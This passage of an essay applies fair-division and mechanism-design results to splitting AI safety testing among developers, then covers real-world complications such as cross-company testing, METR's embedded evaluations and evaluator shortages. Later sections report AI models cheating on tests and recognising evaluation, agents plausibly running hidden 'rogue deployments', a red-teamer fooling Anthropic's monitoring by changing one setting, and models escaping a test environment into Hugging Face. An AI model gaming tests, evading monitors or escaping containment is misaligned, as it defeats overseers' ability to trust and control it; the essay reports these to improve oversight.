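The split also treats money as a full substitute for work. In their survey *Mixed Fair Division*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) describe money as a divisible good that everyone values equally. A start-up short of cash may value money more than a large company does, and C might have to spend $4.2 million on testing before A's payment arrived. C may also lack the staff to do more than half of the work, however much A pays.

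Another objection is that A, the largest developer, can pay to avoid almost all the testing. This is a problem if each developer is supposed to build its own testing ability or examine the hazards it creates, but not if the shares exist only to spread the expense. A pool could require every large member to do some tests itself, though this would raise the total cost.

Finally, the split depends on developers reporting their costs honestly. C could claim that t1 costs it 29 and t2 costs it 24, still below A's costs of 30 and 25. The reported total would rise to 91. C would owe 9.1 and receive 53 for work that actually costs it 42, so it would make a profit of 1.9 instead of bearing a cost of 8.

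### Smaller payments that repair a nearly fair allocation

Developers who dislike large transfers can start from an allocation that is already close to fair and pay only for the excess. In *Tree Splitting Based Rounding Scheme for Weighted Proportional Allocations with Subsidy*, Wu and Zhou (2024) compare this to overtime pay in a factory, where a unit gets extra money only for work beyond its proportional share. Developer i receives

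max(0, c_i(X_i) − s_i × c_i(M)).

The table shows what these payments add up to for six allocations of the running example.

| A does | B does | C does | Total cost | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1, t2, t5 | t3, t4 | t6 | 98 | 3 |
| t1, t2, t5 | t3, t4, t6 | nothing | 94 | 4 |
| t1, t2, t5, t6 | t3, t4 | nothing | 93 | 8 |
| t1, t5, t6 | t3, t4 | t2 | 88 | 10 |
| t2, t5, t6 | t3, t4 | t1 | 85 | 12 |
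| t5, t6 | t3, t4 | t1, t2 | 80 | 32 |

Every allocation requires payments of at least 3, because each puts some developer at least 3 over its limit. Raising the payments from 3 to 4 lowers the total cost by 4, which seems worthwhile. The last step saves 5 but requires another 20 in payments, so it is much less attractive to anyone wary of transfers.

Research on such subsidies usually assumes an outside sponsor, but Klein Elmalem, Gonen and Segal-Halevi (2025) point out in *Weighted Envy Freeness With Bounded Subsidies* that people who divide things in practice use payments that sum to zero. A, B and C don't need a sponsor. Their limits add up to 100 and every total in the table is lower, so the developers below their limits can always compensate those above. In the first row, B is 5 below its limit and can pay A the 3 that A needs. Bid-and-take never produces a total above 100, so a pool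 can always repair its allocations this way if a point is worth the same money to everyone.

Theorists have also worked out how large the payments might have to be. Let the most costly test for any developer cost 1. Wu and Zhou proved that, for any shares, some allocation needs a total subsidy of at most

n/3 − 1/6,

which is about 1.83 for six developers. The best earlier bound, (n − 1)/2, would have been 2.5. No general bound can be lower than n/4. If n equal developers have n/2 identical tests, each developer that does one is half a test over its limit, so six developers with three tests need 1.5. For equal shares, *One Quarter Each (on Average) Ensures Proportionality* (2023) showed that n/4 is always enough.

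The 2025 paper *Proportional and Pareto-Optimal Allocation of Chores with Subsidy* gives a fast algorithm that reaches Wu and Zhou's bound with an allocation that is also Pareto optimal. The algorithm first treats tests as divisible and finds the split with the lowest total cost that keeps every developer within its limit. In the running example, only t1 is split, as in the method for weighted PROP1, and the algorithm gives all of it to A, which has the larger part. The result is the third row of the table, with payments of 8. The theorem's bound is 28.3, five-sixths of B's cost for t1.

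The algorithm misses the allocation that needs only 3 because it considers only allocations that can't be improved by trading fractions of tests. In the first row, C would bear the same cost if it gave t6 to A and did 5/11 of t1 instead, and A would be better off. The algorithm therefore rejects the allocation, even though A and C can't make this trade with whole tests.

The bound comes from counting split tests. If two developers share each split test, n developers need at most n − 1 split tests. Giving a split test to the developer with the larger part adds at most 1/2 to that developer's load. Two split tests with a developer in common add at most 2/3 in total, because that developer can take over one test and give up its part of the other. Six developers have at most five split tests, which form two such pairs with one left over, so the total is at most 2/3 + 2/3 + 1/2 = 11/6.

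Removing envy takes more outside money than restoring proportionality. Suppose there are six equal developers and five identical tests, and five of the developers do one test each. Each of those five exceeds its proportional share by a sixth of a test, so restoring proportionality takes payments totaling 5/6 of the cost of one test. To remove envy, the sponsor has to pay all five the full cost of their tests, because the sixth developer bears no cost. But if the sixth developer pays the 5/6 itself, split equally among the other five, all six bear the same burden and nobody envies anyone.

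### Paying developers enough to be honest

C gained by overstating its costs because its payment depended on its own report. The usual remedy is a second-price rule, which still assigns each test to the developer that reports the lowest cost but pays that developer the second-lowest reported cost.

| Test | Done by | Its cost | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | C | 22 | 30 |
| t2 | C | 20 | 25 |
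| t3 | B | 15 | 18 |
| t4 | B | 10 | 12 |
| t5 | A | 8 | 9 |
| t6 | A | 5 | 6 |
| Total | | 80 | 100 |

C no longer gains by exaggerating its costs. It receives 30 for t1 if it reports any cost below 30, and if it reports more than 30, it loses the test and the profit of 8 it would have made. Understating doesn't help either, because C would have to report less than 15 to win t3, and it would then receive 15 for work that costs it 18. So if a government or foundation pays, every developer does best by reporting its true costs, whatever the others report.

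The sponsor pays 100 for work that costs 80, a premium of 20. C gets 13 of this, B gets 5 and A gets 2. The premium is highest where one developer is much better than its rivals, which may be common for specialised tests. The rule also doesn't stop developers from colluding. A could report 34 for t1 instead of 30, which would cost it nothing and earn C another 4.

If there is no sponsor, the developers could raise the 100 among themselves by share, with levies of 60, 30 and 10. After the payments, A would bear 58 and B 25, while C would gain 3. But a developer could then gain by misreporting its costs for tests it doesn't run. C's cost of 18 for t3 determines what B receives. If C reports 16 instead, B receives 2 less, the total falls to 98 and C's levy falls by 0.2.

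A has a much stronger incentive to misreport, since it funds 60 per cent of the bill and its reports set the payments for t1, t2 and t4. If it reports 23, 21 and 11 for them, just above the winners' costs, the bill falls by 12 and A saves 7.2. C then bears 6.8 instead of gaining 3. Misreporting is risky if A doesn't know C's costs well. If A reported 21 for t1, it would have to do the test and be paid 22 for work that costs it 30.

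These lies can't push an honest developer over its limit, though. If developer i loses a test, the payment for it is at most c_i(t), so i's levy for that test is at most s_i × c_i(t). If it wins a test at a payment p, it bears

c_i(t) − (1 − s_i) × p,

which is also at most s_i × c_i(t), because p is at least c_i(t). Adding up all the tests gives at most s_i × c_i(M), whatever the other developers report. A pool might reasonably accept some manipulation in return for that guarantee.

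### Why the budget does not balance

A better-designed levy wouldn't solve the problem completely. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1979 that, in general, no payment rule can at once always make truthful reporting the best strategy, minimize total cost and have payments that sum to zero (discussed in Nath and Sandholm, *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains*, 2016). *Almost Budget Balanced Mechanisms with Scalar Bids* (2016) notes that the theorem requires a sufficiently rich set of possible costs, but one test and two developers are enough to show the conflict.

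The proof uses a fact that *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) describes as a classic result. Under any rule with the first two properties, each developer ends up bearing the total cost of the work minus an amount that its own report cannot change. Call these amounts h_1(c_2) for the first developer and h_2(c_1) for the second, where c_1 and c_2 are their costs for the test. The cost of the work is the smaller of c_1 and c_2. If the payments sum to zero, the two developers together bear exactly that cost, so

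2 × min(c_1, c_2) − h_1(c_2) − h_2(c_1) = min(c_1, c_2),

which means that h_1(c_2) + h_2(c_1) = min(c_1, c_2). Now let each cost be either 1 or 2:

- If both costs are 1, h_1(1) + h_2(1) = 1.
- If both are 2, h_1(2) + h_2(2) = 2.
- If only the second is 2, h_1(2) + h_2(1) = 1.
- If only the first is 2, h_1(1) + h_2(2) = 1.

The first two lines add up to 3 and the last two to 2, but both pairs contain the same four amounts, so no such rule can exist.

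A pool therefore has to give something up. It could give up a balanced budget and run a surplus, charging each developer its share of what the bill would be without that developer's report. In the running example, those bills are 118 without A, 115 without B and 107 without C, so the levies are 70.8, 34.5 and 10.7. No developer can lower its own levy by lying. But the levies raise 116 to pay a bill of 100, and the other 16 has to leave the pool, since returning it by share would bring back the incentive to lie. A also ends up bearing 68.8, which is over its limit.

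Some rules return part of the surplus without rewarding lying. Cavallo, in *Fairness and Welfare Through Redistribution When Utility is Transferable*, uses redistribution to bring such payments closer to proportionality and envy-freeness. Porter, Shoham and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Fair imposition*, study a centre, much like a regulator, that can impose tasks and payments on parties whose costs it doesn't know, and that wants never to pay out more than it collects. The surplus rule above would satisfy such a regulator, though it would not satisfy A.

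Another option is to ignore one developer's costs and have it absorb any surplus or deficit. Nath and Sandholm call this party a "sink" and prove that when preferences can take any values within a range, every deterministic rule that is truthful and balanced and treats all the options alike must have one. In the running example, giving A no tests would raise the total only from 80 to 82, whereas excluding C would raise it to 93. A would therefore be the natural sink, but the largest developer would then do no testing and take on all the financial risk.

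Developers could also accept a weaker guarantee that honesty is each developer's best choice on average if the others are honest. If they know how likely various costs are for each of them, a rule that economists devised in the 1970s provides this guarantee, achieves the lowest total cost, and balances the budget. The rule may leave some developers worse off than if they had stayed out. New safety tests also have little cost history from which to estimate how likely different costs are.

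The simplest compromise for a real pool is probably to fix the levies before anyone reports costs and keep a reserve to cover any difference between levies and payments. Developers then do best within the year by reporting their true costs. If next year's levies depend on what is left in the reserve, they again have some incentive to understate their costs, but it is weaker and more remote.

### Procedures without money

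If developers can't or won't exchange money, only the assignment of tests can reward honesty, and bid-and-take doesn't reward it. Suppose C reports costs of 31, 26, 16, 11, 9 and 7 for t1 to t6, instead of 22, 20, 18, 16, 14 and 10. The false costs also total 100, so normalisation doesn't reveal the lie. A now takes t1, t2 and t5, B takes t3, t4 and t6, and C does no testing.

Asking developers only for rankings leaves less room for lying but doesn't eliminate it. *Approximate and Strategyproof Maximin Share Allocation of Chores with Ordinal Preferences* (Aziz, Li and Wu, 2020) gives an example in which two developers take turns choosing from four tests, w, x, y and z. From easiest to hardest, the first developer ranks them w, x, y, z and the second ranks them z, x, w, y. If both are honest, the first takes w, the second takes z and the first takes x, which leaves the second with y, its hardest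 test. The second does better by taking x on its first turn. The first then takes y, because it ranks z last, and the second gets z as well as x, its two easiest tests.

A procedure is strategyproof if no developer can gain from such a lie. That is a separate question from how much information the procedure needs, as these four cases show:

| Procedure | What developers report | Is truth always the best policy? |
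|---|---|---|
| Bid-and-take | Costs | No |
| Second-price payments from outside money | Costs | Yes |
| Alternating turns | Rankings | No |
| One turn each | Rankings | Yes |

In the last procedure, the pool decides in advance how many tests each developer will do, and each developer picks all of its tests in a single turn. Its best choice is to take the easiest ones left. In the running example, C could pick one test, then B three, and A would do the remaining two. C's cost would be 10, B's 34 and A's 55, which is close to proportional. But if B picked two and A did three, A's cost would be 75. The pool has to choose the numbers without knowing the costs, and can't adjust them afterwards without giving developers a reason to lie about their costs.

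Aziz and colleagues show that, with equal shares and well-chosen numbers, no developer's load exceeds its maximin share by more than a factor that grows with log(m/n). No choice of numbers avoids that growth. If everyone reports honestly, they can use rankings alone to reach a factor of 5/3 for any number of developers. They do this with a repeating pattern that, for three developers, assigns tests from largest to smallest in the order 1, 2, 3, 3, 2.

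Ensuring truthful cost reports limits how fair a rule can be, even with two equal developers. Li, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *When is Truthfully Allocating Chores no Harder than Goods?*, proved that no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee EF1 with five or more tests. The best factor such a rule can guarantee for the maximin share is 1.5 with four tests and 1.9 with twenty. As the number of tests grows, it approaches 2, a factor that every allocation meets.

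Lotteries do better, as Lin, Tao and colleagues (2026) show in *Truthful-in-Expectation MMS Allocations for Chores*. They give a lottery for developers with equal shares in which lying never lowers a developer's expected cost. Whatever the outcome, no developer bears more than 1.97 times its maximin share, regardless of the number of developers. The bound is 3/2 for three developers and 4/3 for two, and no truthful lottery can improve on the bound for two.

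The simplest version of the method, which has a slightly weaker guarantee, sorts each developer's tests from hardest to easiest and cuts the list into blocks of n. It then draws an allocation in which every developer does one test from each of its own blocks. If A, B and C had equal shares, each would do one test from t1–t3 and one from t4–t6. A would bear at most 30 + 12 = 42, compared with a maximin share of 35.

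A developer gains nothing by lying because the lottery gives it a one-in-three chance of getting each test, whatever it reports. For the same reason, the lottery ignores which developers are better at which tests. The expected total cost is 100, so the pool loses the entire saving of 20 from specialisation. Developers with unequal shares could use their shares as the odds, which would put each exactly at its limit on average. However, Lin and colleagues' bound on the worst outcome applies only to equal shares.

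### Unequal shares with rankings only

For unequal shares, Li and colleagues have a procedure that needs only rankings and comes within a factor of 2 of weighted PROPX. After the removal of any one test, the rest cost a developer at most twice its limit. When everyone ranks the tests in the same order, it works as follows:

1. List the developers from the smallest share to the largest, and put as many as possible in a first group without letting its shares exceed 1/2 in total.
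2. Give each developer in that group one test, starting with the most costly.
3. Hand out the remaining tests from largest to smallest, always to the developer in the second group that has the fewest tests relative to its share.

The second group holds at least half of the obligations, so giving it the remaining tests at most roughly doubles each member's load. The large tests that the first group takes make up for the rounding.

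In the running example, C and B form the first group. C does t1 at a cost of 22, B does t2 at 26, and A does the other four tests at 45. This happens to satisfy weighted PROPX exactly, but it gives the smallest developer the largest test, as bid-and-take did.

Li and colleagues prove that no procedure based on rankings can guarantee a factor below 2, even with equal shares. Suppose two developers divide many tests, and each has a limit of 50, half of what all the tests together would cost it. One of them does the largest test. If it also does another, the largest might account for all of its costs, and removing the other test would still leave it with 100. If it does nothing else, the second developer does all the rest, and its costs might be spread evenly over the tests, so removing one would still leave it with nearly 100.

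The procedure isn't strategyproof in general, and they don't claim it is. When rankings differ, developers pick real tests in the reverse of the order in which the procedure assigns them. With three equal developers and five tests, two of the developers alternate turns, so the trick with x and z works again if all three find the fifth test hardest.

An exception arises when one developer's share is at least 1/2, because that developer is then alone in the second group. It picks all its tests first, and then each of the others picks one. This is the one-turn procedure from the table, so nobody can gain by lying. The pool of A, B and C qualifies because A's share is 0.6.

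### Checking costs instead of relying on incentives

Once a developer has finished a test, an auditor can verify the cost from payroll records, invoices and computing bills, although all these rules assume that nobody can. The pool could assign each test to the developer with the lowest estimate, reimburse the audited cost, and split the total among the developers according to their shares.

Each developer would then bear its share of the actual total, so all would want it to be low. If C estimated 29 for t1, it would still recover only 22. If C estimated 31 to avoid the test, A would run it at a cost of 30, raising the total from 80 to 88 and C's part from 8 to 8.8. This doesn't contradict Green and Laffont, whose theorem concerns costs that stay private.

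The result is weaker than strategyproofness, because honesty is guaranteed to be a developer's best strategy only if the others are honest too. If A wrongly estimated 21 for t1, C would do better by estimating 20 and keeping the test than by reporting its true cost of 22, though this kind of lie helps the whole pool.

Audits create a different problem. They allow wasteful spending, because a developer bears only its own share of each extra dollar: 10 cents for C and 60 for A. If C bought a $1 million instrument for t1 and kept it afterwards, it would pay only $100,000 of the price. An auditor can easily confirm that C bought the instrument, but needs technical knowledge to judge whether C needed it. A price cap for each test, set in advance by independent engineers, would limit the waste.

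Accounts also leave out some burdens, such as the delay to a product when its best engineers spend three months on a shared test. A developer that expects no compensation for such a delay still has a reason to overstate its costs. Antitrust law limits the cost data that competitors may exchange, so the auditor would have to keep each developer's figures from the other members.

If amounts are too hard to verify, independent engineers might still be able to rank the tests by how hard each developer would find them. Turn-taking is strategyproof when these rankings are public, as Aziz, Li and Wu (2019) point out in *Strategyproof and Approximately Maxmin Fair Share Allocation of Chores*, because it then uses nothing a developer could lie about. With equal shares, it also keeps every load within twice the maximin share. The reversed picking order that achieves weighted EF1 with unequal shares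 is also strategyproof if the pool picks for its members according to the public rankings.

For a pool of about six companies, audited reimbursement with price caps is probably more practical than second-price payments. Members pay no more than the work actually costs, and the budget balances. Second-price payments make more sense when a government or foundation is paying and the costs would be hard to audit.

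## What changes when the tasks are real AI safety tests

The procedures described so far assume that a test is finished when the assigned developer says it is, that any developer can be assigned any test, that the cost of several tests is the sum of their individual costs, and that everyone knows the full list of tests at the start. Real AI testing violates these assumptions, so some of the mathematical guarantees no longer hold.

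### Careless testing

A developer may have a low cost for a test because it is good at that kind of testing, or because it tries fewer attacks and stops when the early results look reassuring. Suppose C could do half the work on t1 without anyone noticing, which would cut its cost from 22 to 11. With second-price payments, C would still receive 30 and keep the whole saving. With audited reimbursement, the members would split the saving by share and C would keep only 1.1, so it would have much less reason to skip the work.

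The pool could also repeat a random fifth of the tests. If repeating a test always exposes careless work, a penalty of 55 points would cancel C's expected gain, since 0.2 × 55 = 11. But that penalty is more than five times C's limit, and the repeats would add about a fifth to the pool's costs.

Repeating a test may not show whether the first tester was careless, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, says many evaluations don't measure this variation (*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi, 2026). Lawrence Chan, a former evaluator quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, says models also increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being tested. A hurried tester could easily mistake such behaviour for safety.

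### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

Developers have a reason to test their own models leniently and, less obviously, to test a rival's harshly. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's publicly released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public programming interface (API). Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

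OpenAI compared the Claude models with four of its own:

- The Claude models were slightly better than OpenAI's o3 at following a system's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them.
- They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.
- On questions meant to provoke false answers, they refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers.
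- In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for problems such as sabotage and helping with misuse. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse such as making drugs. Neither company found a seriously misaligned model.

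These results don't suggest that either company simply favoured itself. But each knew that the other was testing its models and would publish at the same time, which may have encouraged fairness. In a pool where C tested A's models and nobody tested C's, C wouldn't have that incentive.

The exercise showed that the quality of a test depends on the pairing of tester and model as well as on the tester's general skill. Human testers had found many of OpenAI's prompts for the instruction test by attacking particular OpenAI models, so when the company reused those prompts on Claude, they could miss weaknesses that only Claude had. In one jailbreak test, Claude matched o3 once OpenAI accounted for mistakes by its automatic grader. The company warned against sweeping conclusions, partly because it knew its own models much better.

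The companies also tested only models that were already public. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access shortly afterwards in a dispute over terms of use. Elon Musk suggested in September 2026 that American and Chinese companies review each other's models, but Curi reports that some people think this is unlikely because competition is fierce.

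### METR tests four companies

An outside evaluator can get access that a rival could not. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, ran a pilot in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had access to their most capable internal models and confidential information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evidence included six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and what the companies disclosed about their monitoring.

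METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. According to Neal & Leroy, METR's lawyers, each company received a private report, and a public report covered all four.

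One METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and managed to disable or fool its monitoring systems with modest effort. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the flaws. Changing a single setting made the system misclassify the activity of internal agents, which was then much less likely to be monitored. METR thought this flaw was very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an evaluator working through a public API would probably have missed it.

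Anthropic seems very unlikely to give OpenAI's staff the same access. In November 2026, after a later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers move faster. A competitor doing that study would have seen that information.

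Outside evaluators are not automatically independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement and rules out evaluators who own Anthropic shares. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), since October 2026 the company has given six METR evaluators access similar to an employee's, and it cannot veto what they publish. METR takes no money from the leading developers but accepts free use of their models. Curi describes closer personal ties. For example, one lead investigator of an OpenAI incident is married to a researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

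Government evaluators can lack independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the US government's AI safety centre, which is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, were informally reporting to the White House.

### What happens when some pairings are forbidden

A pool could protect independence by forbidding developers to test their own models. Formally, each developer i's bundle X_i could then contain only tests from a permitted set, M_i. The pool could protect quality in the same way, by excluding from M_i any test that developer i is not qualified to run.

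Suppose t1, t2, t3 and t4 in the running example examine A's models, so A may do only t5 and t6. The efficient allocation already gives the first four tests to B and C, so it is still permitted and the lowest total cost remains 80. However, a weighted PROPX allocation no longer exists. C can do at most one test, so B must do at least three of the four. Even the three with the lowest costs for B total 51, and removing the smallest leaves 41, which is above B's limit of 30.

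The ban also makes the weighted maximin share (WMMS) harder to meet. Without it, some allocation keeps every developer within 1.02 times its WMMS, but with it the best possible factor is 2. B does t1, t3 and t4 at a cost of 59, C does t2 at a cost of 20, and A, which owes 60 per cent of the work, does two tests at a cost of 13.

This would be a problem even if tests were divisible. Suppose every test costs all developers the same, and each developer's models need testing in proportion to its share. The other developers have to do a fraction s_i of the work, but their limits add up to only 1 − s_i. Everyone can therefore stay within their limits only if

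s_i ≤ 1 − s_i,

which means that no developer's share can exceed one half. This condition is also sufficient when tests are divisible. Here, A's models would need 60 per cent of the testing, while B and C together owe only 40 per cent. A could test B's and C's models, but it would still owe 20 per cent of the work, and only an outsider could do the corresponding tests of A's models. The obvious solution is for A to pay an independent auditor to do them.

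The pool might also forbid reciprocal testing, to prevent two developers from going easy on each other. Three developers could then test one another only in a circle, with A testing B, B testing C and C testing A, or the reverse. If 60 per cent of the work is testing A's models, 30 per cent B's and 10 per cent C's, C would have to do either 60 or 30 per cent of the work, although it owes 10.

The usual algorithms fail because they assume that any developer can take any test. If bid-and-take skips A whenever a test concerns A's models, C takes t1 and retires, B takes t2 and t3 and retires, and nobody is left to take t4. The proof that some developer always remains active requires each test to go to the active developer with the lowest cost for it, which may be A even when A isn't allowed to do the test.

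Giving A an enormous cost for each forbidden test doesn't solve this. Once A's costs are scaled to total 100, the four enormous ones, all equal, become just under 25 each. B's cost for t2 is 26, so the algorithm would still give that test to A. Taking turns fails too. If the order is B, A, A, C, B, A, then B picks t6 and A picks t5, but A also has the next turn and there is no test left that it may choose.

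Even the weaker standards can become impossible to meet. Suppose two developers have equal shares, but only one of them is allowed to do any of four identical tests, so it has to do all four. Leaving one out reduces its load from 100 to 75, which is still above its limit of 50, so the allocation is not PROP1. It isn't EF1 either, because that developer would still have three tests while the other has none.

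A pool can also no longer guarantee to keep every developer within a fixed multiple of its WMMS. If shares are 0.99 and 0.01, and the only test concerns the larger developer's model, the smaller developer must do it and bears 99 times its WMMS. A pool could recalculate each developer's limit using only the tests it may do, but in the running example this would perversely cut A's limit from 60 to 7.8 (60 per cent of 13), simply because most of the tests concern A's own models.

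Payments work better here. B and C can do the first four tests and A can compensate them as before, so that the three bear 48, 24 and 8 points. The general guarantee is weaker, because it depends on a single developer being able to do everything if necessary. But a pool that assigns testers and pays them by formula has an advantage over the market, since A could not choose its tester. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms for a similar purpose, to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

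### Tests that benefit the tester

Testing another company's model can be useful to the tester. OpenAI wrote that the exchange with Anthropic helped it re-examine its own evaluations. Anthropic's tests also covered subjects that OpenAI's usual tests did not emphasise, such as whistleblowing. A developer might therefore want to run a test that others consider a burden.

In the model, such a test has a negative cost. Suppose what B learns from t3 is worth 20 points to it. The test's net cost to B is then 15 − 20 = −5, and the total cost of the efficient allocation falls from 80 to 60. B's cost for all six tests falls from 100 to 80, so its limit drops from 30 to 24. B is better off overall but has less room for other work.

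If the benefits are large enough, the efficient total can be zero or negative, which makes the price of fairness meaningless because it is a ratio. The cost of fairness still works because it is a difference. Fairness standards that involve removing a test also need adjusting, since removing a beneficial test makes a developer worse off. Aziz, Moulin and Sandomirskiy showed that weighted PROP1 and Pareto optimality are always compatible, even with mixtures of benefits and burdens, but most other guarantees for chores do not carry over automatically.

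A more serious problem is that the tester may benefit at the other company's expense. If B's 20 points come from learning A's methods, and A loses 20 points of competitive advantage, the industry gains nothing. The formula would still record a saving of 20 and favour B as the tester. The pool could correct this by adding A's loss to B's cost, but that loss would be very hard to verify.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that when evaluators work inside a company, it can limit such losses by supervising them, restricting what they take away, and requiring them to wait before joining a competitor. These safeguards make little sense for an evaluator who already works for the competitor.

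### Costs that don't add up

Much of the expense of testing is in the setup. METR could use the same benchmarks for several companies, and OpenAI found that more standardisation would make future exchanges easier. Charnock and colleagues propose standard contracts for the same reason.

When related tests take less work together than separately, even weighted PROP1 can be impossible to satisfy. Suppose two developers have equal shares, and each would need 90 points of work to set up for ten related tests, plus 1 point per test. Doing all ten takes 100 points, so each developer's limit is 50. A developer that does two or more tests still has at least 91 points of work after leaving one out, so each developer can do only one test, and eight are left unassigned.

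Giving each developer five tests still satisfies EF1 and the maximin share, but each then spends 95, for a total of 190, compared with 100 if one developer did all ten. It is better for one developer to do all the tests and the other to pay it 50. An outside evaluator could also pay for the set-up once and charge each developer its share, so no one would have to choose which developer does the work.

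### Tests that arrive one after another

By the time OpenAI and Anthropic published their results, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which the exercise did not cover. A testing pool would similarly have to assign work before it knew which models its members would release next. *Online Fair Allocations with Binary Valuations and Beyond* (Wang and Wei, 2025) studies the strictest version of this problem, in which each test goes to a developer as soon as it arrives, the decision is final, and nobody knows anything about future tests.

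Their results assume equal shares:

| Possible costs of a test | Developers | What an online method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | any number | EF1, the maximin share and the lowest total cost, all at once |
| one of two values | two | twice the EF1 bound and 5/3 of the maximin share |
| one of three values | two or more | no fixed factor for EF1 |

When each test's burden can take only two values, no deterministic method can improve on the factor of 2 for EF1 or get below 3/2 for the maximin share. A method that meets any fixed factor for EF1 cannot also keep the total burden within a fixed multiple of the minimum. If a developer's existing work can make a new test more burdensome, there may be no guarantee for any of these standards, even when each test adds only 0 or 1 to the developer's burden.

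A small case explains why three costs are so much harder than two:

| Developer | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 100 | 1 | 10,000 |
| D2 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Suppose D1 gets the first test. D2 must get the second, because otherwise D1 would have two tests and D2 none. If D1 then gets the third, it still bears 100 after leaving that test out, while D2's test would cost D1 only 1. If D2 gets the third, it still bears 10,000 after leaving one out, while D1's test would cost D2 only 100. Either way, the remaining load is 100 times what EF1 allows, and larger numbers can make that factor arbitrarily high. If the pool had known about all three tests in advance, it could have given the first two to D1 and the third to D2. If D2 had received the first test instead, swapping the two developers' costs for the later tests would have produced the same problem.

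Developers in a real pool would know more than this, because they usually have some idea of what they will release in the next few months. They could therefore assign tests in quarterly batches, and the pool should keep a running account of each developer's load. Suppose the six tests in the running example come up every quarter. If bid-and-take starts afresh each quarter, C does t1 four times a year and bears 88 points out of 400, or 2.2 times its limit.

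With a running account, C's limit rises by 10 points each quarter, and C gets no more tests while its accumulated load exceeds that limit. C does t1 in the first quarter, which brings its load to 22. It gets no tests in the second quarter, when its limit is only 20, does t1 again in the third, and gets none in the fourth. Its load for the year is 44, which is 1.1 times its limit of 40, while A and B finish within their limits. Wang and Wei's results show that this method has no general guarantee, but it protects C much better than treating each quarter separately.

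Some safety work has no clear end. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment inside companies, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A pool could count each quarter as one test, but changing the evaluator every quarter would waste the knowledge the previous one had built up.

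### Too few evaluators

The model assumes that somebody has time to do every test. Testers told Axios that they sometimes get days instead of weeks to study a new AI model. They often share one connection to it, with a cap on use, so they cannot run large tests before release. The computing cost of thorough benchmarks is also rising.

Some tests also need expensive materials. The evaluation company EquiStamp was asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that governments such as Russia's and North Korea's bid up the price. A benchmark with 20 flaws would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million for the flaws alone. Six developers buying separate sets would spend $6 million to $12 million, so sharing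 one set could save $5 million to $10 million.

Evaluators are harder to share than benchmarks. When METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they had six days on site, could not query the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues expect assessments inside companies to draw evaluators away from other research and pre-release testing. Demand for evaluators is also growing. Stan reported that all the White House Accord's signatories have agreed to hire outside auditors.

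Assigning tests to developers would bring in engineers and computing power that nonprofits don't have. It is a good way to build common benchmarks and maintain shared software, where independence matters less and other developers can check the work. It is little help with audits that require a company's secrets, because competitors can't do them.

More money for outside auditors would help with those. Donations have allowed METR to hire more researchers and experienced managers. But many qualified people already work for AI developers, so hiring them mostly moves expertise from developers to auditors. Training new evaluators also takes time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that the field must grow without lowering its standards. They recommend accreditation for auditors, and joint teams when no single organisation has all the necessary skills.

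Money also doesn't guarantee access. Chan told Axios that evaluators depend on companies' voluntary cooperation and so have to stay on good terms with them. He attributed short deadlines, usage caps and expensive benchmarks to that dependence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors in November but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised.

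The most useful division is probably for developers to build shared tools and outside auditors to examine individual companies. Developers would then owe the auditors money, computing power and access to models. Money and computing power can be split exactly by share, which avoids the rounding problem with whole tests. But every company has to give enough access for an adequate audit, however small its share.

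### What antitrust law may restrict

Developers that agree to share tests are also competitors, so American antitrust law applies to their agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts treat agreements such as price fixing as automatically illegal. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms.

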